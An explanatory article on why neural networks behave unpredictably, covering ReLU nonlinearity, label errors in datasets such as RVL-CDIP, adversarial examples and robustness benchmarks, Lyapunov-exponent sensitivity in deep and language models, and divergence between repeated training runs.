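# Unpredictable Behaviour and the Spread of Data Errors in Neural Networks

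## Neural networks, faulty data and what "unpredictable" means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. Neural networks recognise images, translate languages, write software and help to control vehicles. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers use them when they have plenty of inputs with known outputs but no general procedure for getting from one to the other. The approach has two weaknesses. First, the examples always contain some mistakes, and the fitting procedure treats these the same as correct answers. Second, nobody wrote the rule that the finished network follows, so nobody can look it up to find out what the network will do with an input unlike any of the examples.

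### Layers, weights and ReLU

A network consists of small units called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) define in *The Transformer Cookbook* as max(0, z). It leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

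*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network that tells people from dogs. Its "human" unit receives 0.17 from a unit for paws, 0.76 from a unit for a head of hair and 0.98 from a unit for two legs. With weights of 0.2, 12.7 and 10, the weighted sum is 0.17 × 0.2 + 0.76 × 12.7 + 0.98 × 10 = 19.486. Adding a bias of −9 gives about 10.5, which is positive, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. The "dog" unit has a bias of −5 and a weighted sum smaller than 5, so its total is negative and ReLU returns 0. Real units rarely represent features as clear as paws, as Donner and colleagues warn, but the arithmetic is the same.

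Units that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In an image network, early layers might respond to edges and simple shapes, and later ones to faces or whole objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

### Why a nonlinear function can surprise

A linear function responds to a change the same way everywhere. If f(x) = 3x, raising x by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, whether x started at 0 or at 1,000, and two measurements are enough to draw the whole line. A nonlinear function's response depends on the starting value, so the effects of separate changes do not simply add up. ReLU makes a network nonlinear. Without it or a similar function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function.

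Two ReLU units are enough to show what can go wrong. Take

f(x) = ReLU(10x − 5) − ReLU(10x − 6).

| x | ReLU(10x − 5) | ReLU(10x − 6) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Both units output 0 up to x = 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.6, only the first unit is active, and f rises ten times as fast as x. Beyond 0.6, the second unit cancels any further rise, and f stays at 1.

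Someone who tests f only at points below 0.5 gets 0 every time and learns nothing about the step, whether they test a thousand points or a million. They would get the same results from a function that is 0 everywhere, or from ReLU(10x − 5) on its own. At x = 1, however, f gives 1, the zero function gives 0 and ReLU(10x − 5) gives 5.

Anyone can read the step off the formula for two units, but not off the formula for a larger network. Yang and colleagues show that ReLU layers can exactly reproduce any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) cites a result by Montúfar and colleagues that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Each piece is simple, but the whole function is hard to check because there are so many pieces and a test result on one may not hold on its neighbour.

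### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The network computes an output for an example, and a loss function measures the gap between that output and the recorded answer as a single number. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. *Growing Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this method often finds a good solution but is not guaranteed to find the best one. The loss measures only how closely the output matches the recorded answer, whether or not that answer is true.

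The step function above also shows how training can leave part of a function unchanged. Suppose every training example has x below 0.5. Both units then give 0, and they still give 0 if their weights change slightly, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't move the step. The function's value at 0.6 then depends on the starting weights, not the data.

Developers usually fine-tune an existing network for a new purpose rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the network further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The old and new skills share the same weights.

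A language model is a neural network for text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. In the first and longest phase of training, the loss is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next, so the "right answer" is whatever the writer wrote. To produce text, a program uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

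### Kinds of error in the data

The simplest data error is a random wrong label. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sets out the standard model for two possible labels, in which each label flips with the same probability η, below one half, whatever the example. Given enough data, this kind of noise does surprisingly little to mislead. A rule that is wrong on a share r of cases disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)r, which grows with r, so a more accurate rule still fits the noisy data better. If η is 20%, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong a tenth of the time disagrees with 26%.

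That argument fails for systematic errors, which follow a consistent rule that a model can learn as readily as any other. If annotators regularly file one kind of document under the wrong heading, the wrong rule fits the data better than the right one, and collecting more data from the same annotators only adds evidence for the wrong rule.

In data poisoning, someone deliberately puts errors in the training data. Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise by who or what selects the examples. With noise, chance determines which examples can be corrupted, whereas a poisoner can choose the alterations that do the most harm, up to some limit on their number.

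Data can also be faulty because something is missing. Pascal VOC is a collection of photographs in which boxes mark the objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 1,835 missing boxes in the training images, compared with 1,120 badly placed boxes and 29 with the wrong class. Checking only the existing labels would have missed the largest category of error. A dataset may also lack whole kinds of example, which leaves no faulty entry to find.

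*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines label errors in a widely used collection of 400,000 scanned pages, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed each label they rejected or doubted. In the training portion, 10.45% of the labels were wrong, or 8.97% excluding pages that fit more than one category. Across the whole collection, about half of the mislabelled pages belonged in none of the 16 categories.

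These figures depend on how the categories are defined. The creators of the collection never published definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. On a sample of 1,500 pages, their annotators reached an agreement score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The pattern of the errors is harder to explain by differences of opinion. Résumés had an error rate of 1.5% and letters one of 31%, and 84% of the letters that received a corrected label were memos.

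One case shows a systematic error passing into the trained models. The collection contains several hundred copies of a placeholder page for images that are not available online, most of them labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 placeholder pages in the test set as advertisements, including 11 that had a different label. The test set also contains errors, as do other standard test sets. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 12% of the labels on ImageNet's validation images are incorrect.

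A network interpolates, or memorises, its training set when it fits every example exactly, including the wrong ones. (In everyday mathematics, interpolation means estimating values between known points, but here it means only the exact fit.) Such a fit is possible because a continuous function with enough linear pieces can pass through any finite set of points. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) notes that deep networks tend to interpolate their examples whether the labels are right or wrong. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no sign that the data were sound, so researchers also look at clean test error, the error rate on unseen examples with correct answers.

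### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

People call networks unpredictable for three separate reasons, and a network can be well behaved in one respect and badly behaved in another.

One kind of unpredictability is sensitivity to small changes in the input. Between 0.5 and 0.6, the step function magnifies every change tenfold. Changes to pixels that are too slight for a person to notice can also change an image classifier's answer. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

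"Unpredictable" can also refer to variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data produce different networks if their random starting weights differ. Umar and colleagues trained groups of ten networks that differed only in their starting weights. When the labels were correct, large networks in a group computed their final answers from nearly equivalent values. When some labels were wrong, those values differed from run to run even in large networks, although all ten had trained on the same wrong labels.

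The remaining meaning of "unpredictable" is surprising behaviour on new kinds of input. The pages in RVL-CDIP come from the litigation archive of the American tobacco industry, and nearly all the legible ones are in English. Models that worked from the page image alone lost 16 to 28 percentage points of accuracy when Larson and Leach gave them documents from other sources. This drop could not be foreseen from the original test scores because the test pages came from the same archive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the same problem in general-purpose systems an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use.

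None of this requires the finished network to be random. Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, a network is an ordinary function that gives the same output for the same input. The step function is also deterministic, yet it surprises anyone who has seen its output only for inputs below 0.5.

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, because the program that picks the next token usually draws it at random from the model's probabilities. Operators can switch off the random draw by setting a control called the temperature to 0, so that the program always picks the most likely token. Even then, answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one request about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent to a model 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000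 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause was the server's arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of addition. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but running the model was still the only practical way to find out what the answer would be.

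Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, proved that their own engine gives repeatable results, under stated assumptions about the hardware and software beneath it. They also tested existing engines. One, in a mode meant to remove the effect of batching, gave bit-for-bit identical results in all 784 comparisons on one model but in only 209 of 784 on another. They add that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still repeat the same wrong output every time.

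Testing runs a network on chosen inputs and checks the results, so it can expose faults but cannot rule them out for untested inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that every input meeting one stated condition produces an output meeting another. For the step function, such a proof could establish that the output is at most 1 for every x.

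## How small changes in the input grow or fade through the layers

The step function in the previous section has only one layer of ReLU units, and it magnifies every change in its input tenfold when the input is between 0.5 and 0.6. In a deep network, each layer acts on the output of the layer before it, so the magnifications multiply. Even a modest factor per layer can therefore make a change enormous or almost erase it.

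### Multiplying the layers' derivatives

The derivative of a function of one variable is the factor by which the function multiplies a very small change. A layer has many inputs and many outputs, so it has one derivative for each pairing of an input with an output. The grid of these derivatives is the layer's Jacobian matrix. After L layers, a small input change δx has become approximately

J_L × … × J_2 × J_1 × δx,

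where J_1 is the Jacobian of the first layer, J_2 that of the second, and so on.

*Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) splits each Jacobian into two matrices. One contains the layer's weights, and the other contains the slope of each unit's nonlinear function at the unit's current total input. A ReLU unit has slope 1 when its total input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so for ReLU the slope matrix just switches units on and off.

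In the step function, the first layer multiplies a change in x by 10 in both units, and the output subtracts one unit from the other. At x = 0.3, both units are off, so the overall factor is 0. At x = 0.55, only the first is on, and the factor is 10. At x = 0.8, both are on, and the factor is 10 − 10 = 0.

If each of 50 layers multiplies a change in the input by 1.2, the change grows by a factor of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. If each layer multiplies it by 0.9 instead, only about 0.5% of the change is left after the last layer.

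A deep network can magnify a change 9,100 times even without nonlinear units. It would then magnify a given change by the same factor at every input, whereas in a nonlinear network the factor depends on the input.

The figure of 9,100 also depends on every layer stretching the direction that the previous layer stretched. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal changes and halves vertical ones, and the next does the opposite. Either layer alone can double a change, but the two together leave every change at its original size.

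### Lipschitz constants and Lyapunov exponents

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify the difference between any two inputs. For the step function it is 10. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on the constant for the whole network, but this limit can be loose. For the step function, with ordinary straight-line distances, the two layers have constants 10√2 and √2, so the limit is 20, twice the true value.

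Some components have no finite Lipschitz constant. One is self-attention, which language models use to add a weighted average of values from other tokens to each token's internal values. The weights depend on the tokens themselves. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) cites proofs that softmax, the function that turns scores into these weights, never passes on more than half of a change. But self-attention as a whole can amplify a change without limit if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, so finding a Lipschitz constant for a language model requires restricting the inputs first.

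The finite-time Lyapunov exponent describes the growth at one particular input x:

λ(x) = (1/L) × ln σ(x),

where σ(x) is the largest factor by which the product of the L Jacobians can stretch a small change at x. It is the average growth rate per layer on a logarithmic scale. A steady gain of 1.2 gives an exponent of about 0.18, and a gain of 0.9 gives about −0.11. A positive exponent means that some small changes grow on their way through the network, and a negative one means that all of them shrink.

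### Order and chaos in random networks

Before training, the weights are random, which makes the average growth possible to calculate. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, did this for very wide networks. They drew the weights from a bell curve with variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of inputs to a unit. In their examples the overall size of the signal settled within about four layers, so later layers all stretched changes by about the same amount on average. That amount is

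χ₁ = σ_w² × (average squared slope of the nonlinear function).

χ₁ (chi-1) is the average factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small change. If a layer multiplies the length by 1.2, χ₁ is 1.44, and if it multiplies the length by 0.9, χ₁ is 0.81. ReLU has slope 1 for about half of the totals in a random network and slope 0 for the rest, so its χ₁ is σ_w²/2, which equals 1 when σ_w² = 2.

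If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where two similar inputs become more alike with each layer. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where they drift apart. Poole and colleagues simulated networks that used tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, so the drift was limited. After about 20 layers, the two signals typically approached a fixed degree of similarity.

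Neither phase suits a very deep network. As Storm and colleagues explain, training sends corrections backwards through the same Jacobians, so the corrections to early layers fade away in the ordered phase and can become too large in the chaotic phase. Developers therefore choose starting weights that put χ₁ close to 1. A stricter version of this rule keeps the gain close to 1 in every direction. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a survey of about 200 papers, Farid (2026) reports that the stricter version made it possible to train image networks with 10,000 layers.

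### Ridges of sensitivity between classes

The calculation of χ₁ no longer applies once training has changed the weights. Storm and colleagues examined trained networks. They generated 40,000 points in a plane and trained networks of various sizes to classify them as inside or outside a circle. In narrow, deep networks, the Lyapunov exponent was high along a thin ridge that followed the circle and low elsewhere. This makes sense because the output has to change from one answer to the other over the short gap between neighbouring points of different classes.

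Adding layers sharpened the ridges, while widening the network made them fade. Storm and colleagues suggest that a very wide network can separate the classes without a steep step because it can spread its inputs over many dimensions.

They found a similar pattern in a network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.88% accuracy. It made more mistakes on images with high exponents. When they altered a 9 step by step until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose near the switch and fell afterwards. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) reports ridges of high exponents on the class boundaries of neural ODEs, in which a continuous flow replaces the separate layers.

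These measurements come from particular networks, but Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, proved when a ridge must appear and when it need not. They considered two equally common classes whose examples form round, bell-shaped clouds of the same width. At a distance r from the boundary between them, the ideal classifier gives one class the probability 1/(1 + e^(−αr)), where α is larger for clouds that are further apart or more compact. This curve is steepest at the boundary. If α = 4, its slope is 1 at the boundary and about 0.07 at a distance of 1, so the probabilities have a ridge.

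A classifier's last step turns a raw score, called the logit, into the probability. With cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, the ideal logit in this example is simply αr, which has slope α everywhere and so has no sensitivity ridge. If the developer instead trains the score with squared error to match targets of −1 and 1, the ridge returns, even though both classifiers draw exactly the same boundary. Panahi and colleagues showed that with three or more classes, sensitivity can even be lowest at the boundary. An engineer who maps sensitivity to find weak spots therefore needs to know which loss the developer used and at which layer to measure.

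### Adversarial examples

An attacker can look for the direction in which a network amplifies changes most and alter the input in that direction. Even in a linear function, many tiny alterations can add up. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose these numbers run from 0 to 1 and a score is their weighted sum, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise raises or lowers each number by 8/255 (about 0.03), most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.02. If an attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers the others by the same amount, the score moves by 0.96. A network can therefore pass tests with random noise and still fail against an attack of the same size.

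In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) traces the discovery of adversarial examples like these to two early papers. The older is *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013). The most widely studied defence since then has been adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network the right answers to them.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with a standard combination of four attacks. In July 2026, Bunzel compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each of three photo collections. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, CIFAR-100 has 100, and the version of ImageNet used here has 1,000.

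| Collection | Largest change per colour value | Most robust model, unaltered images | Same model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The accuracy figures under attack are also upper limits, because an image the model classifies correctly under these four attacks might be misclassified under a fifth. Adversarial risk is the share of inputs that have a misclassified point within a given small distance. For the CIFAR-10 model, it is at least 24.7%.

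Part of the accuracy gap between defended and undefended models comes from differences in design. Where Bunzel could compare two models with the same architecture, the defended one was on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

### Measurements in language models

A language model converts each token of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers can change these numbers by as little as they like, even though the text itself can only change by whole tokens.

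Farid measured how training affects stretching in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. For each layer, Farid divided the largest stretch of a small change by the growth of the signal. In the six-layer model, the average logarithm of this ratio rose from 0.75 before training to 2.32 at the end, which corresponds to a rise in the ratio from about 2 to about 10. In the twelve-layer model, the average logarithm rose from 0.59 to 2.17.

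The network as a whole changed much less. Its exponent, here not corrected for signal growth, rose from 0.87 to about 1.1 in the smaller model and from 0.45 to 0.58 in the larger one. The directions that successive layers stretched most had become less aligned, as in the example of the two layers that cancel out. Multiplying the worst cases of the layers together would therefore greatly overstate the sensitivity of these models. Farid used eight prompts of 16 tokens and two models that are tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for large models.

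Jaca and colleagues added small random changes of a fixed size to the embeddings of a prompt, then had the model write out its reasoning without any random choice of tokens. The resulting texts diverged in sudden jumps separated by calmer stretches. This is probably because a small change has no visible effect until it tips the choice between two almost equally probable tokens, after which the model continues from a different text. Within the model, self-attention and the ordinary feed-forward layers enlarged the changes. Normalisation, which rescales the signal, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output, counteracted that growth.

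Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed the model the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings instead of choosing a token at each step. The prompt stayed fixed, so the same function acted repeatedly on its own output. Across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this loop either settled into repeating text or behaved chaotically, with a positive exponent. The outcome depended on the temperature and on a constant vector that Jones added inside the network. In a detailed scan of one small model, 30% of the settings tested were chaotic, and 74% of a random sample of those chaotic settings remained chaotic for 100,000 steps.

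Jones also proved that, for a few settings, repeating loops exist and attract nearby states. The proof uses interval arithmetic, which bounds the rounding error. The evidence for chaos, however, comes from long but finite runs. Some recent methods feed averaged embeddings back to a model, but ordinary text generation is a different system because it uses separate tokens and a growing context.

### What "chaos" can mean in a finite network

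Strictly speaking, chaos is a property of a system's long-run behaviour. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, defines the Lyapunov exponents as the limits of the average growth rates as the number of steps goes to infinity. This definition suits a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step and can run indefinitely. In the random recurrent networks that Clark analysed, chaos sets in when the connection strength exceeds 1, in the limit of infinitely many units.

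In an ordinary layered network, a change in the input can grow only until the last layer. If a change of one billionth grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer, it reaches only about 0.000009 after 50 layers and would need about 114 layers to reach a size of 1. As long as the network's Lipschitz constant is finite, a precise enough input will always give an output as precise as required. In a chaotic system that never stops, no fixed input precision is enough for all time. Poole and colleagues therefore use the term "transient chaos" for networks.

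The exponent also varies from input to input in a finite network, whereas in a typical chaotic system its long-run value is the same for almost every starting point. Without this variation between inputs, there would be no ridges between classes.

Farid sorts the parallels between neural networks and chaotic systems by the evidence for them. The transition between order and chaos has been proved, but only for idealised random networks. The ridges in trained classifiers and the stretching in Pythia have been measured. The idea that some prompts lie in a "basin" from which the text inevitably falls into a repeating loop is still a conjecture. For ordinary text generation, much of the vocabulary of chaos remains an analogy, because the context gets longer with every token, so the system can never return to an earlier state. Jaca and colleagues found that plots of their models' internal states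 resemble those of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of the atmosphere. This supports the comparison but does not prove that the models are chaotic in the strict sense.

### Stable networks that no algorithm computes

Adversarial training has made image classifiers less sensitive to small changes in the input, but it has not removed the sensitivity. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and several colleagues have proved that, for certain problems, networks that are both accurate and stable exist but training does not find them.

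Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, consider ReLU networks in which the developer fixes the number and size of the layers in advance. They construct classification problems for which, given enough data, three things are true with high probability. Some network of the chosen size classifies all the training and validation data correctly. Every network of that size misclassifies some of those points after arbitrarily small changes to them. A network of a different size, adapted to the data, is correct on all the points and in a small region around each.

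The proof uses a square divided into stripes, where the correct label alternates between 0 and 1 from one stripe to the next and the stripes get thinner towards the left edge. All data points labelled 0 lie on the bottom edge, and all those labelled 1 lie a tiny height δ above it. A very small network can classify all the points by dividing their height by δ. But if δ is 0.001, the network magnifies vertical changes 1,000 times, and moving a point by 0.001 reverses the answer.

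A network that ignores the height has to follow the stripes. With one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, its output along the bottom edge has at most 101 straight pieces, so it can switch between the two answers at most 101 times. If the data cover many more stripes than that, no network of this size can classify them all without relying on the height, however it is trained, but a larger network could.

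The result shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't establish whether recognising photographs is one of them. The amount of data it requires is at least a constant times P^1.5, where P is the product of the layer widths after adding one to each. For one hidden layer of 99 units, that is 1,000 times the constant. For ten such layers it is 10³⁰ times the constant, far beyond any dataset unless the constant is extremely small. The better network is guaranteed to be correct only within a small region, and doubling the number of data points makes the region's radius 16 times smaller.

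Bastounis and colleagues conclude that methods with a fixed architecture, including adversarial training, cannot eliminate the instability. This conclusion follows for the problems they construct. For image classifiers, their account is compatible with Bunzel's finding that adversarial training reduced accuracy, but that reduction could have other causes.

The second theorem, on computation, assumes that an algorithm can read the training data to any chosen precision but never exactly, much as a computer cannot store 1/3 exactly as a binary fraction. For any algorithm, even one that makes random choices, and any success rate above one half, some training sets have a nearly optimal network, but the algorithm succeeds less often than that rate. The stripes example shows why, because a network of fixed size can fit the points if δ is any positive number, but not if δ is 0 and there are enough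 stripes. An algorithm that has read only finitely many digits cannot always tell whether δ is 0. The difficult training sets may differ between algorithms, so the theorem does not identify a dataset on which every algorithm fails.

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Hansen reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper from 2022. According to the University of Cambridge, the paper shows that for some problems stable and accurate networks exist, but no algorithm can produce them, however much data it has. The researchers also began to classify the cases in which an algorithm can succeed.

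This work comes closest to practice in medical imaging. A scanner does not record everything about the body, so two clearly different images can produce almost the same measurements. If the images differ by 1 unit and the measurements by 0.001, any method that reconstructs both correctly must magnify the difference in measurements 1,000 times, and it will also magnify noise in the same direction. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) cites work by Antun and colleagues that attributes the instability of reconstruction networks to not accounting for what the scanner fails to record. Older methods, which look for an image that a few components can describe, do not have this problem.

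## Why repeated training runs give different networks

Two runs of the same program on the same data can produce different networks. This can happen because a small change that enters during training passes through thousands of weight updates.

### Training as a repeated map

Each training step turns the current weights into new ones. If θ_t stands for all the weights after step t, then

θ_{t+1} = T(θ_t, ξ_t),

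where T is the update rule and ξ_t is everything about the step that is left to chance. Training applies this rule over and over, starting from θ_0.

Several parts of training involve chance. The starting weights are random. Each step usually uses only a small batch of examples, so the order of the data affects every gradient. Hardware also adds rounding differences. Fixing the seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, repeats the starting weights and the data order, but not necessarily the rounding. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the starting weights leads to a very different final network.

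The effects of random starting weights and random data order don't simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training 300-million-parameter language models five times under each of three conditions. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both would have given about 0.0105. Five runs are too few for precise estimates, but either source alone seems to produce most of the spread seen when both vary.

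A network with one weight shows how a tiny difference can decide the outcome. Take the loss

L(w) = (w² − 1)²/4,

which, apart from a constant, is an example from Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*. The loss is 0 at w = 1 and at w = −1, with a hump of height 0.25 between them. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. With η = 0.1, gradient descent replaces w by 1.1w − 0.1w³. Starting weights of 0.001 and −0.001 move apart by about 10% per step, and after 100 steps they are close to 1 and −1. Starting weights of 0.5 and 0.502 are just as far apart, but both end at 1.

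### Disturbing one of two identical copies

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how far real networks behave like this. Ordinary repeated runs mix all the sources of chance together, so they removed every difference except one that they introduced themselves. Their "spawn-and-perturb" experiment works as follows:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step.
2. Copy it, and add a small disturbance to the weights of one copy.
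3. Train both copies to the end with the same data order, the same random alterations of the images and repeatable arithmetic.
4. Measure how different the two finished networks are.

Without a disturbance, the two copies came out exactly identical, which confirmed that nothing else was separating them.

The main measure of difference was the loss barrier. Let θ and θ′ be the final weights of the two copies and ℓ the loss on the training data. The barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

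ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′).

The first term is the loss of a network whose weights are a mixture of the two networks' weights. The other terms subtract the same mixture of the two networks' losses. In the one-weight example, the barrier between w = 1 and w = −1 is 0.25, measured at the halfway point, w = 0. A barrier near zero suggests that both copies lie in the same valley of the loss, in which case a developer can average their weights without ruining the network. Kwok and colleagues checked 11 evenly spaced values of α for each pair.

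The first experiments used ResNet-20, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Disturbing the initial weights by 0.01% of their size reliably produced a large barrier. Changing a single weight, out of roughly a million, was also enough. This change was well below hardware noise, so rounding alone should be able to make two runs diverge.

The same disturbances produced much smaller barriers 0.5% of the way through training than at the start. Halfway through, a disturbance had to be about 10% of the initial size to produce one. Wider, shallower networks and a slower initial increase in the learning rate made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers caused by disturbances at the start.

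A barrier does not prove that two networks compute different functions, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons of one network to match the other as closely as they could, but this did not lower the barriers. A better matching method might lower them, but the networks' internal values had also diverged, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

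### Pre-trained networks

Fine-tuning starts from weights that have already been trained, and Kwok and colleagues found it far more stable. They trained a larger classifier on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Early disturbances of up to 1% of the initial size left barriers that rounded to 0.00, even though the weights still moved apart. Two copies can therefore end up far apart and still share a valley. The final distance between their weights was about 39.4 for a disturbance of 0.001% and 39.5 for one of 0.1%.

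More pre-training did not always improve stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT language models saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two tests of drawing inferences from text, the model with the most pre-training had the largest barriers. On one of these tests it was also the most accurate, at 91% compared with 89% and 84% for the others, so a less stable starting point isn't necessarily worse. Longer pre-training also reduced stability in some cases when they fine-tuned OLMo, a newer language model, on mathematics problems.

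Language models can also become sensitive to small changes again in the middle of pre-training. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps and disturbed its weights at various points by about one part in 100,000. When they did this at step 2,000, the disturbed and undisturbed copies disagreed on the most probable next token in 35.7% of cases 200 steps later. After 1,000 further steps they disagreed in about 27% of cases, compared with 1 to 1.5% for a disturbance at step 4,000.

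These differences barely showed in the loss. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, the disturbance at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers, yet both copies scored 56.0%. Liu and colleagues explain that many of the changed predictions were between options with nearly equal probabilities, so a slight shift changed the top choice but hardly affected the loss.

They got similar results when they disturbed the optimiser's running averages of past gradients instead of the weights. Those averages help determine the next step, so the state of a training run includes more than the weights. The sensitive period also fell at different times for different seeds. In OLMo, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, the disagreement was only about 2.3%, so the figures for the small model may greatly overstate the effect in larger ones.

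### Why "chaotic" is too strong a word

In a chaotic system, a small difference typically grows exponentially until it is as large as the system allows. Kwok and colleagues looked for this pattern in ResNet-20, but neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. Although they call the early phase "chaotic", their measurements support sensitivity to the starting point rather than chaos in the strict sense.

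Differences between nearly identical networks do grow exponentially under unusual conditions. Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using all the training examples at every step and very large learning rates. At a rate of 10, the differences roughly doubled with each pass through the data for about 30 passes, then levelled off. The Lyapunov exponent was therefore positive, but only for a short early phase. Training was fastest at a rate of about 7.5, near the point where almost every starting network showed exponential growth. At a rate of 0.01, the loss fell smoothly.

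Whether a small difference between two runs grows or shrinks depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its slope changes. In a direction with curvature S, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the difference by about 1 − ηS. With η = 0.01, a curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9, so the difference changes sign and shrinks. A curvature of 210 gives −1.1, so it changes sign and grows. The difference grows when the curvature is above 2/η, which is 200 here, or below zero, as it is near w = 0 in the one-weight example.

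Networks often train close to this threshold, a phenomenon that *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) named the "edge of stability". In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a typical run. When the largest curvature rises past 2/η, the weights start to swing with growing amplitude and the loss goes up. The swings then push the weights towards a region of lower curvature, and they die down once the curvature drops below 2/η. This cycle repeats while the loss falls over the long run.

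The exact path of training is hard to analyse, but Cohen and colleagues derived an equation for its average over time, and this equation accurately predicted the long-term course for several kinds of network. They studied training that uses all the data at every step, so extending the equation to random batches is an open problem.

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined language model pre-training runs with up to 787 million parameters. Training at the edge of stability was common, but it disappeared when the learning rate or batch size was small enough. All the runs had negative curvature. Both the edge of stability and negative curvature let differences between runs grow for a while, but an engineer cannot use either to predict which network a particular run will produce.

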